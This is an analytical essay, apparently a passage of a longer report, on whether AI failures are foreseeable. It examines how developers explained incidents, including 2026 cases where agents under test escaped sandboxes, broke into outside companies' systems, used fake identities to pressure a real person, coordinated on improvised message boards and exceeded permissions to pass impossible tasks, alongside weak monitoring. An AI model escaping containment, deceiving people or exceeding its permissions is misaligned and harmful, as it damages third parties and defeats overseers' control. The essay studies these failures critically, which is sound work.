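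1. Developers can predict a model's overall performance from the amount of data and computing power they use to train it.
2. They cannot predict all of its particular abilities and behaviors.
3. Failures come from particular abilities and behaviors.
4. Developers therefore cannot foresee failures.

In the first premise, "overall performance" usually means a model's average accuracy at predicting the next piece of text across a large collection. This average improves fairly smoothly as models grow, but it does not show whether a model can pick a lock or will flatter its users.

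The second premise led to a dispute in the early 2020s over "emergent abilities", tasks that small models almost always failed and larger ones suddenly managed. Critics replied that the suddenness came partly from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time will complete the task about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it will succeed about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Its accuracy on each step has improved steadily, but anyone looking only at completed tasks will see a jump.

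A developer who scores the individual steps could therefore foresee some abilities. But this helps only with abilities that somebody thought to test, and it is less useful for behaviors such as flattery, which have no steps to score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes clear that prediction remains difficult. A group of models may be harder to predict than a single one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents working together can fail in ways that none of them would alone, and that replacing a model with a newer version can fundamentally change how the group behaves.

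So the second premise is largely true, and the third is reasonable. But the conclusion does not follow, because a developer may foresee a kind of failure without being able to predict any instance of it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, and people have a million conversations with it every day. Nobody can predict which conversations will go wrong, but we should expect about 100 a day.

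The same example shows why a clean test is a poor excuse for not foreseeing a failure. If the developer tests 1,000 typical conversations before release, there is a 90% chance that none will contain the dangerous advice. Finding no failures in 1,000 conversations rules out only rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A 0.3% rate would still mean about 3,000 dangerous conversations a day, so a clean test gives the developer no good reason to be surprised by the first complaint.

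Unpredictability is also a reason to take precautions, as Miller and colleagues argued about Tay. Even without knowing what will go wrong, developers can release a model to a few users first, limit what it can change, and keep the previous version ready. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues for looking for hazards, the conditions that come before a loss, then redesigning the system to remove them or adding controls that return it to a normal state.

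Some AI failures may still be epistemic accidents. Downer's theory suggests that these should be more common in AI than in aviation, since AI developers change their designs constantly and don't have decades of experience with each one. But an accident is epistemic only if the false belief behind it was reasonable. Boeing's engineers had tests and years of flights to support their trust in the straps. AI developers already know how unreliable their tests are, so by late 2026 a developer whose system passed its evaluations has a weaker excuse than Boeing had.

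### Agents that share infrastructure

In 2018, Matthijs Maas was among the first to apply Perrow's theory to AI. According to a summary in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), he argued that even narrow AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their designers have goals besides safety and are racing competitors. The summary suggests that making AI easier to interpret, limiting its autonomy or speed, and keeping it out of some important functions could reduce the risk. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a difficulty with such remedies: decentralizing a system loosens the coupling but makes the system more complex, while centralizing it does the reverse.

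Perrow's ideas seem to fit AI agents better than a single chatbot. For example, several agents might work in the same company's cloud account. One deletes a file it takes to be unused, another finds the file missing and restores an old version, and a third releases the result to customers. Each action might be sensible given what the agent knew. Agents that exchange messages and change the same files can affect each other in many ways nobody planned, which is what Perrow means by interactive complexity.

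Whether they are also tightly coupled depends on the company. If the third agent can release software on its own, the mistake may reach customers within minutes. If an employee has to approve each release and has time to examine it, the system has some slack. As with air traffic control, engineers choose much of the coupling. Classifying "AI agents" as a whole, as Perrow did with industries, would therefore be a mistake. Agents come close to his description when they work fast and without approval in systems that other people depend on, but not when they work in a well-isolated sandbox.

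Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than it seems, because two agents running on the same model may well miss the same errors. Leveson and colleagues describe a similar problem with Challenger, where managers relied on a backup O-ring, but when the first O-ring failed, it caused the backup to fail too. Agents can also influence each other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents based on the same language model played a game where they had to agree on names, and infers that a small group of agents may set the conventions for all the others.

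Researchers have described many ways in which groups of agents fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers misunderstood messages, botched handoffs, and errors or malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that a group can fail even if every agent in it behaves as intended. *EAIR* (2026), which lists normal accidents among the precursors to its categories, cites a study of fifteen such risks. The study found that these risks arose fairly often and that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them.

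This work makes it harder to call the next such failure unforeseeable. A company may be unable to predict which agent will mislead which other agent, but it has no excuse for not knowing that errors can spread between them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI has to describe the relevant interactions. A developer that calls its accident normal in Perrow's sense should therefore be able to explain which faults combined, why each seemed tolerable on its own, and why nobody had time to step in. If one agent did the damage because somebody had given it access it did not need, the accident was not normal in that sense, even if it surprised the company.

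## How AI developers describe surprise in their own reports

Developers usually explain their failures in plainer terms than Perrow or Downer would. They write that the case was rare, that an employee broke the rules, or that somebody set up a test wrongly. Each explanation implies a claim about what the company could have foreseen, and outsiders can sometimes check that claim.

Google published two such explanations in 2024. In February, it switched off its Gemini chatbot's ability to create images of people, three weeks after launching the feature, because some of the images were historically inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, apologized in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. In May, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, to all US users of its search engine. Some gave absurd advice, such as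 using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google responded in *AI Overviews*.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the chatbot. That September, Anthropic published a postmortem on three faults that had made its Claude models' answers worse for several weeks. The problem had at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

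The 2026 accounts concern cybersecurity tests in which agents acted against real organizations. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic reported them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It changed its explanation a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and again in early September in a longer assessment.

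The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its own tests had targeted real people, and it published its *Incident Report* (2026) on August 4. On September 18, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

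| Account | What was unexpected | Where the cause lay | Earlier signs admitted | Tense and voice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavan, February 2024 | Inaccurate images and needless refusals | The model's tuning | Known "traps" of older image generators | Past, active, with "our tuning" as the subject | Switch off images of people, then test |
| Google, May 2024 | Odd answers to odd searches | Rare queries, satire, some users | None specific | Past, with "we" for the tests and repairs | More than a dozen technical changes |
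| xAI, May 2025, quoted by Gizmodo | Political replies to unrelated questions | An unnamed employee | None in the quoted passages | Past, passive | More checks on prompt changes |
| Anthropic, September 2025, reported by InfoQ | Weeks of worse answers | Three infrastructure faults | Complaints that looked like normal variation | Past and present, mostly active | Repairs and new internal processes |
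| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internet access in tests meant to have none | A misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with a supplier | None before the July review | Past, then conditional: safeguards "could have prevented" it | More monitoring, checks on suppliers |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | How severe the models' behavior was | The test setup and the models | Milder cases in its own publications | Past, first person: "we should have" | Live blocking, new tests, rules for partners |
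| AISI, August 2026 | The "extent and severity" of the behavior | The agents' persistence and AISI's test design | An old risk judgment it had not updated | Passive for the judgment, active for the delay | Less internet access, live monitoring, redesigned tests |
| Google, September 2026, reported by Sabin | Internet access during the tests | The supplier's testing process | None | Present for principles, past for repairs | The supplier changed its process |

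### The wording of the admissions

xAI gave the time of the change to Grok's prompt, about 3:15 in the morning, but not the name or job of the person who made it. "An unauthorized modification was made", it wrote. The company's review process "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). When xAI described its remedy, it switched to the active voice: "We will put in place additional checks and measures".

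AISI used both passive and active voice in one sentence. It wrote that the risk of giving agents internet access "was judged to be acceptable" for earlier models, but "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Readers learn that AISI was slow to reassess the risk, but not who accepted it or when.

Raghavan used the active voice but made the tuning the subject. He wrote that Google's tuning of Gemini to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show ...". If those cases were clear, somebody at Google could have listed a few and tested them before the launch. Raghavan did not say whether anybody had.

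Engineers and civil servants routinely write in the passive, so its use is weak evidence of evasion. It mainly helps a reader decide what to ask next.

### "New" and "more severe than expected"

OpenAI called its July incident "unprecedented", and AISI described the behavior in its tests as "possible, sustained, and new". Such a claim is fair if the writer has looked for earlier cases of the same kind and found none. An earlier case with a known date would refute the claim if the developer knew about it.

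In AISI's tests, agents invented identities and used them to pressure a real person into accepting harmful code. AISI says it had never seen agents target real people in this way. But tighter limits on internet access could have blocked these actions even if nobody had foreseen the deception, and AISI already used such limits in all its other evaluations. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the agents had also not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI admits it was slow to update an old judgment, and that delay explains the failure better than the novelty of the agents' behavior does.

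AISI also had a late warning, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21 and the AISI agents' actions took place between July 25 and 28. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated environment, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Still, anyone at AISI who read the news had four days' notice that an agent in a cybersecurity test might attack a real organization. That was little time to redesign the test, but AISI could have paused it, since on July 28 it stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

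The software developer Willison (2026) found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled safeguards. He wrote this after reading the report, so hindsight may have influenced his judgment. But AISI knew about both conditions beforehand because it had chosen them.

Anthropic made a narrower claim in its September assessment, which states that the incidents "do not represent categorically new failure modes", because its earlier publications had described models that reasoned their way around objections or took reckless steps to finish a task. The company had missed how severe such behavior could become. Claims about severity are harder to check than claims about novelty, since almost every serious failure has milder predecessors. An investigator can at least ask whether the developer had tested for the severe version.

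Before the incident, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Such a test would probably have exposed the problem before release. But Anthropic modeled the test on the incident, so the result does not show that anyone could have thought of the test earlier.

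The earliest of the four incidents Anthropic has now found happened in January 2026, and nobody noticed it until August. When other models went wrong in April and May, developers could truthfully say that they knew of no precedent, although Anthropic's records contained one. Searching those records would not have taken much effort. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. Before that, it had run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts from most of its high-risk evaluations. A search in the spring might still have missed the January incident, as the first July search did.

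### Rare cases

Google's defense of AI Overviews is the clearest example of a developer attributing failures to rare inputs. Google tested the feature with "samples of typical user queries" and on a share of live traffic, but millions of people then entered searches that had not come up in testing. Almost nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. Few websites discussed the question seriously, so the summary relied on a satirical article that a geology software company had republished.

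A developer can fairly call a failure rare if it had estimated the rate beforehand, multiplied it by the expected number of uses, and found the result tolerable. Rarity is not a defense if many different rare failures are common when taken together. No tester would have thought of the question about rocks, but someone could have foreseen that a search engine would receive strange questions and find jokes among the results. Testers are also unlikely to find unusual queries by sampling typical ones.

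Google reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview led to a violation of its content policies. The figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content rather than errors in general, so a wrong but harmless answer might not count.

Rates for agents depend heavily on which runs a developer counts. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found ten among 122, or about one in 12. Nine of those ten came from AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5, so that model acted outside its task in about a fifth of its runs. The tasks and models differed too much for a direct comparison. But every agent at AISI had internet access, whereas Anthropic did not report how many of its runs had a live connection. Anthropic's low rate may therefore be due more to isolation from the internet in most runs than to restraint by the models.

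OpenAI similarly stressed that the AISI incident and others in outside tests of its models happened under conditions "that did not reflect ordinary deployment". That reassures ordinary users, but it does little to explain why the testers were surprised, since they had chosen those conditions.

### Blaming users or an employee

Google also blamed some users. It cited "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results", and many faked screenshots. Microsoft had likewise called the abuse of Tay an attack. Blaming misuse implies that the company could foresee ordinary behavior but not the misuse. That is reasonable if the users needed unusual skill or an unpublished trick, but not if people get the same result by accident or any tester would have tried the same thing. Asking a silly question takes no skill, and someone who asks how to keep cheese on a pizza may sincerely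 want cooking advice.

Google's complaint about fakes was legitimate. It said that the advice attributed to it on leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy had never appeared, and suggested that people search to check. But it had already restricted when the summaries appear, so a new search could not show what somebody had seen the week before, although Google's own logs could.

xAI's explanation places the cause inside the company but outside its rules. Every employer knows that staff sometimes get around controls, so the kind of failure is foreseeable even if the act is not. The explanation is fair when the company had a control that normally worked and the employee defeated it in a way that would have been hard to anticipate. It is less fair when many people could have made the change, when nobody enforced the review, or when it had happened before.

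The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt for biased political statements in February, three months before the May incident. That gave xAI good reason to expect another attempt, and in May it responded by making sure that employees could not change the prompt without a review. It would look as though xAI had either failed to keep a promise, if it had announced the same safeguard in February, or failed to learn from the earlier incident, if it had announced nothing.

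Outsiders cannot check much of xAI's account. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI did not disclose what happened to the staff involved. A log of who could edit the prompt, and who had done so since February, would answer more questions than the label "unauthorized" does. xAI later posted Grok's prompts publicly, which may help outsiders notice future changes.

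### Misconfigured tests

Anthropic and Google both traced their 2026 incidents to tests run by Irregular, an outside security company. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Calling this a configuration error implies that the plan was sound and somebody made a mistake carrying it out. The label is fair if the organizations had agreed on the setting and checked it, and the check failed for some unusual reason, but it is misleading if nobody checked or the plan was unclear.

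The evidence suggests that the failure was foreseeable. Anthropic conceded in July that it could have validated every internet connection beforehand and monitored the logs live, and in August that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". An Irregular spokesperson told Axios that the same security issues led to similar incidents with other developers' models. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Each side could therefore have assumed that the other was handling the problem.

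Anthropic had anticipated the wider danger. In early April, its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. "What this work missed was evaluations", it wrote in August, "and third-party evaluations above all." One of the incidents happened in April, the month the effort began. The kind of failure was known but the specific instance was not, and the precautions did not cover the place where it happened.

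Blaming the configuration also draws attention away from the model. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model that lets it act. Anthropic reasoned that because Claude had been told it was offline, it arguably had good reason to think the real systems it found were part of the exercise.

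By September, the company had withdrawn much of this defense. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in its incident after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the setting was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

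Google has kept to an explanation like Anthropic's first one. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, referred to "the changes they've now made", where "they" means Irregular. Google does not consider the incidents misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time it recognized a real company, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini首次被曝突破测试环境 入侵三家公司系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Adkins also used the incidents to support Google's training. She said they show the importance of training models to behave responsibly, according to i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026).

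One of Anthropic's models had also stopped. When researchers reran that incident from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so Anthropic suspects the real outcome was lucky. Gemini's three stops are better evidence than one, but Google could test its explanation by rerunning those incidents the same way.

### Signs that looked like noise

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem involved a different kind of surprise. Users had complained since August that Claude's answers were getting worse, and they were right. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of status updates, reports that the company had found the causes by September 12. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

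A developer who says a signal became clear only later is claiming that it first looked like ordinary noise. This is plausible for Claude, because its answers vary anyway and some users probably complain every week. As with the testers' remarks about GPT-4o, Anthropic could support the claim by publishing the number of complaints in an ordinary month beside the number in August. A sharp rise, or examples that engineers could reproduce, would count against it.

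In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic is most emphatic that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic is responding there to an accusation of bad faith, but it could have acted in good faith and still been slow to notice the problem.

A more specific warning appears in Anthropic's August 2026 account. Anthropic trains its models by rewarding success on practice tasks, but some faulty tasks reward cheating. Automated monitors flagged some of these, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the incidents, although it found no definitive root cause. It recorded the flags at the time, but whether the reviewers were careless depends on how often the monitors had been wrong before.

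### Why first reports are guarded

Developers have good reason to be cautious. Anthropic published its July report a week after it began reading the transcripts, and later blamed its overconfident claims partly on wanting to disclose quickly. Waiting for the September assessment would have improved its explanation but left other developers without a public warning for more than a month.

An early admission could come up in a lawsuit, and other companies' lawyers also read these reports. The law firm Lowenstein wrote that two accident disclosures in nine days showed the risk was "no longer hypothetical", which makes it harder for anyone who has a similar accident afterward to claim surprise.

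Candor can also draw political criticism. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives made a fair criticism of Anthropic, using evidence the company had disclosed. It used Anthropic's dates to point out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and added that nothing suggested Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the incidents on their own.

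Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July, and Google confirmed its own only after the Wall Street Journal asked. It thought disclosure was unnecessary because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped by itself. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months", though the company had apparently known for about seven weeks. Google's silence did embarrass it somewhat, but another company comparing the two cases might well decide that silence had hurt Google less than openness had hurt Anthropic.

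AISI has no product to sell and no shareholders, which may be why it named its own outdated judgment as a cause within a week of the alert. Anthropic made comparably frank admissions, but mostly in its second and third accounts. AISI still has a reputation to protect, and its incident report calls it "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". In October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most testing.

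A company that has had only a week to investigate could write that it has not yet checked whether anyone raised the problem earlier. This would admit no fault and would be more accurate than claiming that nobody could have known or leaving the question out.

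## One incident in several accounts: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found evidence of its involvement on July 20 and published its first account the next day, when it had barely begun to investigate. Over the following ten weeks, the company, reporters, bloggers and policy researchers variously called the event unprecedented, a warning shot, the result of missed warnings, and something experts had long predicted. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different parts of the event and to what different people knew.

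### How the description changed

On July 21, OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", but it did not quite claim that nobody could have expected it. In the same announcement, it predicted that such incidents would become "more commonplace" as models got better at hacking, which suggests that it did not find the event baffling. It also noted that AISI's tests had shown models becoming able to sustain long cyber operations, and concluded that "these theoretical capabilities" also apply in the real world.

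An OpenAI spokesperson again called it "an unprecedented incident" three days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The word also appears in the AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). "Unprecedented" can also be a boast when a company sells capable models. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI had written "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

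The claim was fair given what the public knew in July. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the break-in the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called it "possibly the first of its kind". He was right to hedge, because Anthropic's models had got into outside organizations' systems earlier in the year, though Anthropic learned of this only after OpenAI's disclosure.

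OpenAI also had its own precedent for the first half of the event. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish its work, although its instructions were to report only on an internal channel. OpenAI seems to have disclosed this case the day before it disclosed the break-in.

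Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) used the phrase "warning shot" on July 22, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) used it on July 28, about a month before OpenAI did. Both articles said that experts had been giving such warnings for years, and presented those warnings as ignored. OpenAI adopted the phrase on August 26 but presented the warning as new, describing the incident as evidence of what highly capable agents "are now able" to do.

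OpenAI published a technical report and a summary that day. In the technical report, it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote that they "should have" done so, and that the incident "should never have occurred". OpenAI therefore admitted in the summary that somebody ought to have responded earlier, whereas in the report it acknowledged only that an earlier response was possible. The difference may be accidental, or lawyers may have read the technical report more closely, since state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to keep its documents.

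Reporters noticed the admission at once. Axios titled its article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but wrote in the first sentence that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the signs. Both descriptions can be right because some employees saw the signs and others who needed to know about them did not.

Other writers thought the event had been predictable for much longer. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argued that little about it was new. On August 29, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called it "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. On September 29, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had raised concerns with executives months before the break-in.

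### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI's technical report ends with a timeline that begins on April 20, when an agent first left a file in a shared service where it was not supposed to write. The 21 entries before July 8 show the agents' behavior getting steadily worse. Investigators reconstructed most of these entries from logs afterward, though anyone who reads them in order will probably feel that a break-in was bound to happen. OpenAI had no warning from logs that nobody had read, but those logs do show what it could have found by looking.

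The technical report describes three occasions on which staff noticed something before the break-in.

| Date | What staff noticed | Was it specific? | Did it reach someone able to act? | Was there a cheap response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unapproved message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Yes | Unclear | Yes, with more than six weeks to spare |
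| June 27 | An alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board during a test | Yes | Yes, the on-call staff | Yes, stopping one test run |
| July 5 | Agents in control of an internal service | Yes about the damage, less so about the agents' behavior | Partly | Yes, keeping the tests stopped for longer |

The timeline includes the July 5 incident but omits the June 27 alert and what the team saw in late May. OpenAI mentions those two only in the body of the report, and the shorter timeline in its summary omits them too. A timeline of "key technical events" need not include everything that people noticed, but a reader who relies on it will miss the two earliest opportunities to act.

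The late May observations were specific. "Agents are exchanging messages" and "agents are reaching the internet" each suggest a precaution, unlike the GPT-4o testers' remark that something felt "slightly off". OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told, so we don't know whether the team kept the observations to itself or reported them to somebody who did nothing, which would be a different failure by someone else.

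The team may have had innocent reasons not to worry about messages between agents, since OpenAI trains some agents to work together and nobody knew of any harm. But a search at the time might have found something worse. OpenAI later discovered that on May 26, during unrelated research, agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. It has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but it was a near miss involving the same outside company, and OpenAI had the records for six weeks before the larger incident.

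The June 27 alert is the strongest evidence against OpenAI. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. The alert alone might have been what Wohlstetter calls noise, because the agents were taking a hacking test and a tool that looks for attacks will find some. But the responders looked further and found that the agents had improvised a message board and were using it to move through the network, which was not part of the test. After the responders had separated this signal from the noise, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

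OpenAI has not explained this advice or published the number of similar alerts the staff handled that month. The staff may not have been sure who was allowed to stop a test, because OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on this. Stopping would have delayed the researchers somewhat without affecting customers, because the model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

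The events of July 5 suggest that stopping one run might not have prevented the break-in. After an internal service failed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the route they knew about, and told the software's developer the next day. Tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

The responders had treated the event as a security failure and fixed the security problems. If they had also treated it as misalignment, they might have asked what the agents were trying to do and whether the agents would try again. OpenAI writes that the significance of the communication between agents was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. Yet one team had seen the message board in late May, and responders had identified it again eight days before. This resembles the memo that stalled at Babcock and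 Wilcox before Three Mile Island, because in both cases people other than the decision-makers had the information.

"Ignored" is therefore too simple a description of what happened with all three signs. We don't know what happened to the first. The on-call staff considered the second but misjudged it, and OpenAI acted on the third but misunderstood it.

OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. This is its best defense, and a good reason for not predicting the route they took. But by late May, employees had seen agents getting onto the internet when they were not supposed to, and after that OpenAI could no longer rely on its earlier tests of the sandbox.

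### Was it a rare combination of events?

In its technical report, OpenAI also attributes the agents' behavior to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The three events it identifies are that the test contained impossible tasks, the models persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their own goals. This explanation resembles Perrow's description of small faults that happen to combine.

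Each of the three was fairly common, and somebody had noticed each one beforehand. Before the incident, OpenAI had scores showing that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the test's creators had suspected some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI considers long persistence valuable in a model. Staff had seen the messages in late May and again on June 27.

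The three events were not independent either. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. The figure would have been about 22% if agents had been equally likely to discuss any task. Agents with impossible tasks kept going and looked for help because they could not finish. The impossible tasks led to the other two events, so the combination was probably less rare than three independent accidents would be.

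### The employees' emails

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Straits Times, is based on emails that the reporters saw. Two employees told top executives they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The story dates the emails only to "months before" the models "went rogue".

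The employees' emails were a fairly strong warning. They were written before the break-in, reached people with the authority to act, and identified a specific weakness. OpenAI has since confirmed that it was already using automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the tests that led to the break-in. The employees therefore only needed to persuade OpenAI to use an existing precaution more widely.

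The reporters write that the two employees "were ignored", but according to the photograph's caption, executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. By that account, the executives heard the concern and put the schedule first. This may be worse than ignoring it, and it makes it harder to claim later that nobody had thought of the problem. According to an AI-generated summary above the story, OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues, but this does not explain why the monitors were off.

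The employees warned that the company would not notice a break-in, but they did not predict the break-in itself. About a week passed before OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This supports the employees, but the estimate may be generous. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behavior, so the current version may do better on these agents than the June version would have.

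### Predictions made before the event

People who say an event was predicted should be able to produce a document that predates it. On August 6, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The institute can point to earlier work, including two exercises in 2025 and a report from February 2026.

In the exercises, held in April and June 2025, participants worked through an invented crisis in which a leading AI company loses control of a system. In the August article, the Institute for Security and Technology states that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what models could do, which would have been a useful warning for OpenAI. Six months earlier, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) had drawn a different lesson from the same exercises, that policymakers did not understand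 what losing control of AI would mean. Both lessons may be true, but the one about monitoring became prominent after a failure of monitoring, as we would expect if hindsight had changed which result seemed important. The Institute's own post about the exercises, in May 2025, was titled "Responding to the Unknown".

An exercise is also weak evidence of foresight because its designers choose the scenario. It shows that they thought the crisis was possible and worth rehearsing, but not that they thought it was likely.

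The February report comes closer to a prediction. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed seven indicators of a growing risk that people will lose control of AI. One is "unauthorized resource acquisition", which covers a model getting access it was not supposed to have. Another is manipulation, which includes coordination with other AI systems that gets around human control. Both happened in July. But the indicators also include deception, scheming, self-preservation and gradual changes in behavior, so almost any serious misbehavior by an AI agent would match at least one of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gave no probabilities or dates, took no position on the current level of risk, and wrote that "unknown unknowns" dominate the subject. These limits were sensible, but they make the report hard to describe as "what we knew".

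The report was also less useful in predicting where the danger would arise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a scale from 0 to 5, on which misbehavior that appears only in research and controlled tests is Level 1, or low. They recommended monitoring models continuously after deployment. But the July break-in began in a controlled test of a model that OpenAI had not deployed and did not plan to deploy.

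In August, the Institute rated the incident Level 2 because the agents had reached real systems. It had found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, and on one reading of the February scale, two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3. A scale that leaves this much to judgment can be made to fit many different events in hindsight. The August article's open questions included exactly how the agents had collaborated.

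The Institute for Security and Technology had described the general pattern in a February interview. Its *Q&A* (2026) said that people would lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly", a phrase borrowed from Hemingway's line about bankruptcy. This description fits six weeks of minor violations followed by a few days of attacks, but it also fits most of the disasters that Turner studied.

METR made a more precise forecast. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR studied "rogue deployments", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden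 a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier ones to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months".

METR also said that agents were already routinely deceiving people or going beyond their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Its examples included agents breaking out of sandboxes and getting onto the internet. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

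Most of this fits the July incident. The agents had hard or impossible tasks, went beyond their permissions to get a passing score, and stopped when OpenAI shut the tests down. One difference is that OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so they were running with permission, even though nobody had permitted what they did. METR had also found agents relatively weak at stealth and strategic judgment, but the July agents were better organized than that finding suggests.

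METR published the report on May 19, about a week before the OpenAI team saw agents on the internet. OpenAI had taken part in the study, so at least some of its staff must have known about it. By the end of May, the company had an outside report that this kind of behavior was routine and had seen it on its own network, and each should have made the company more concerned about the other.

### What surprised an investigator

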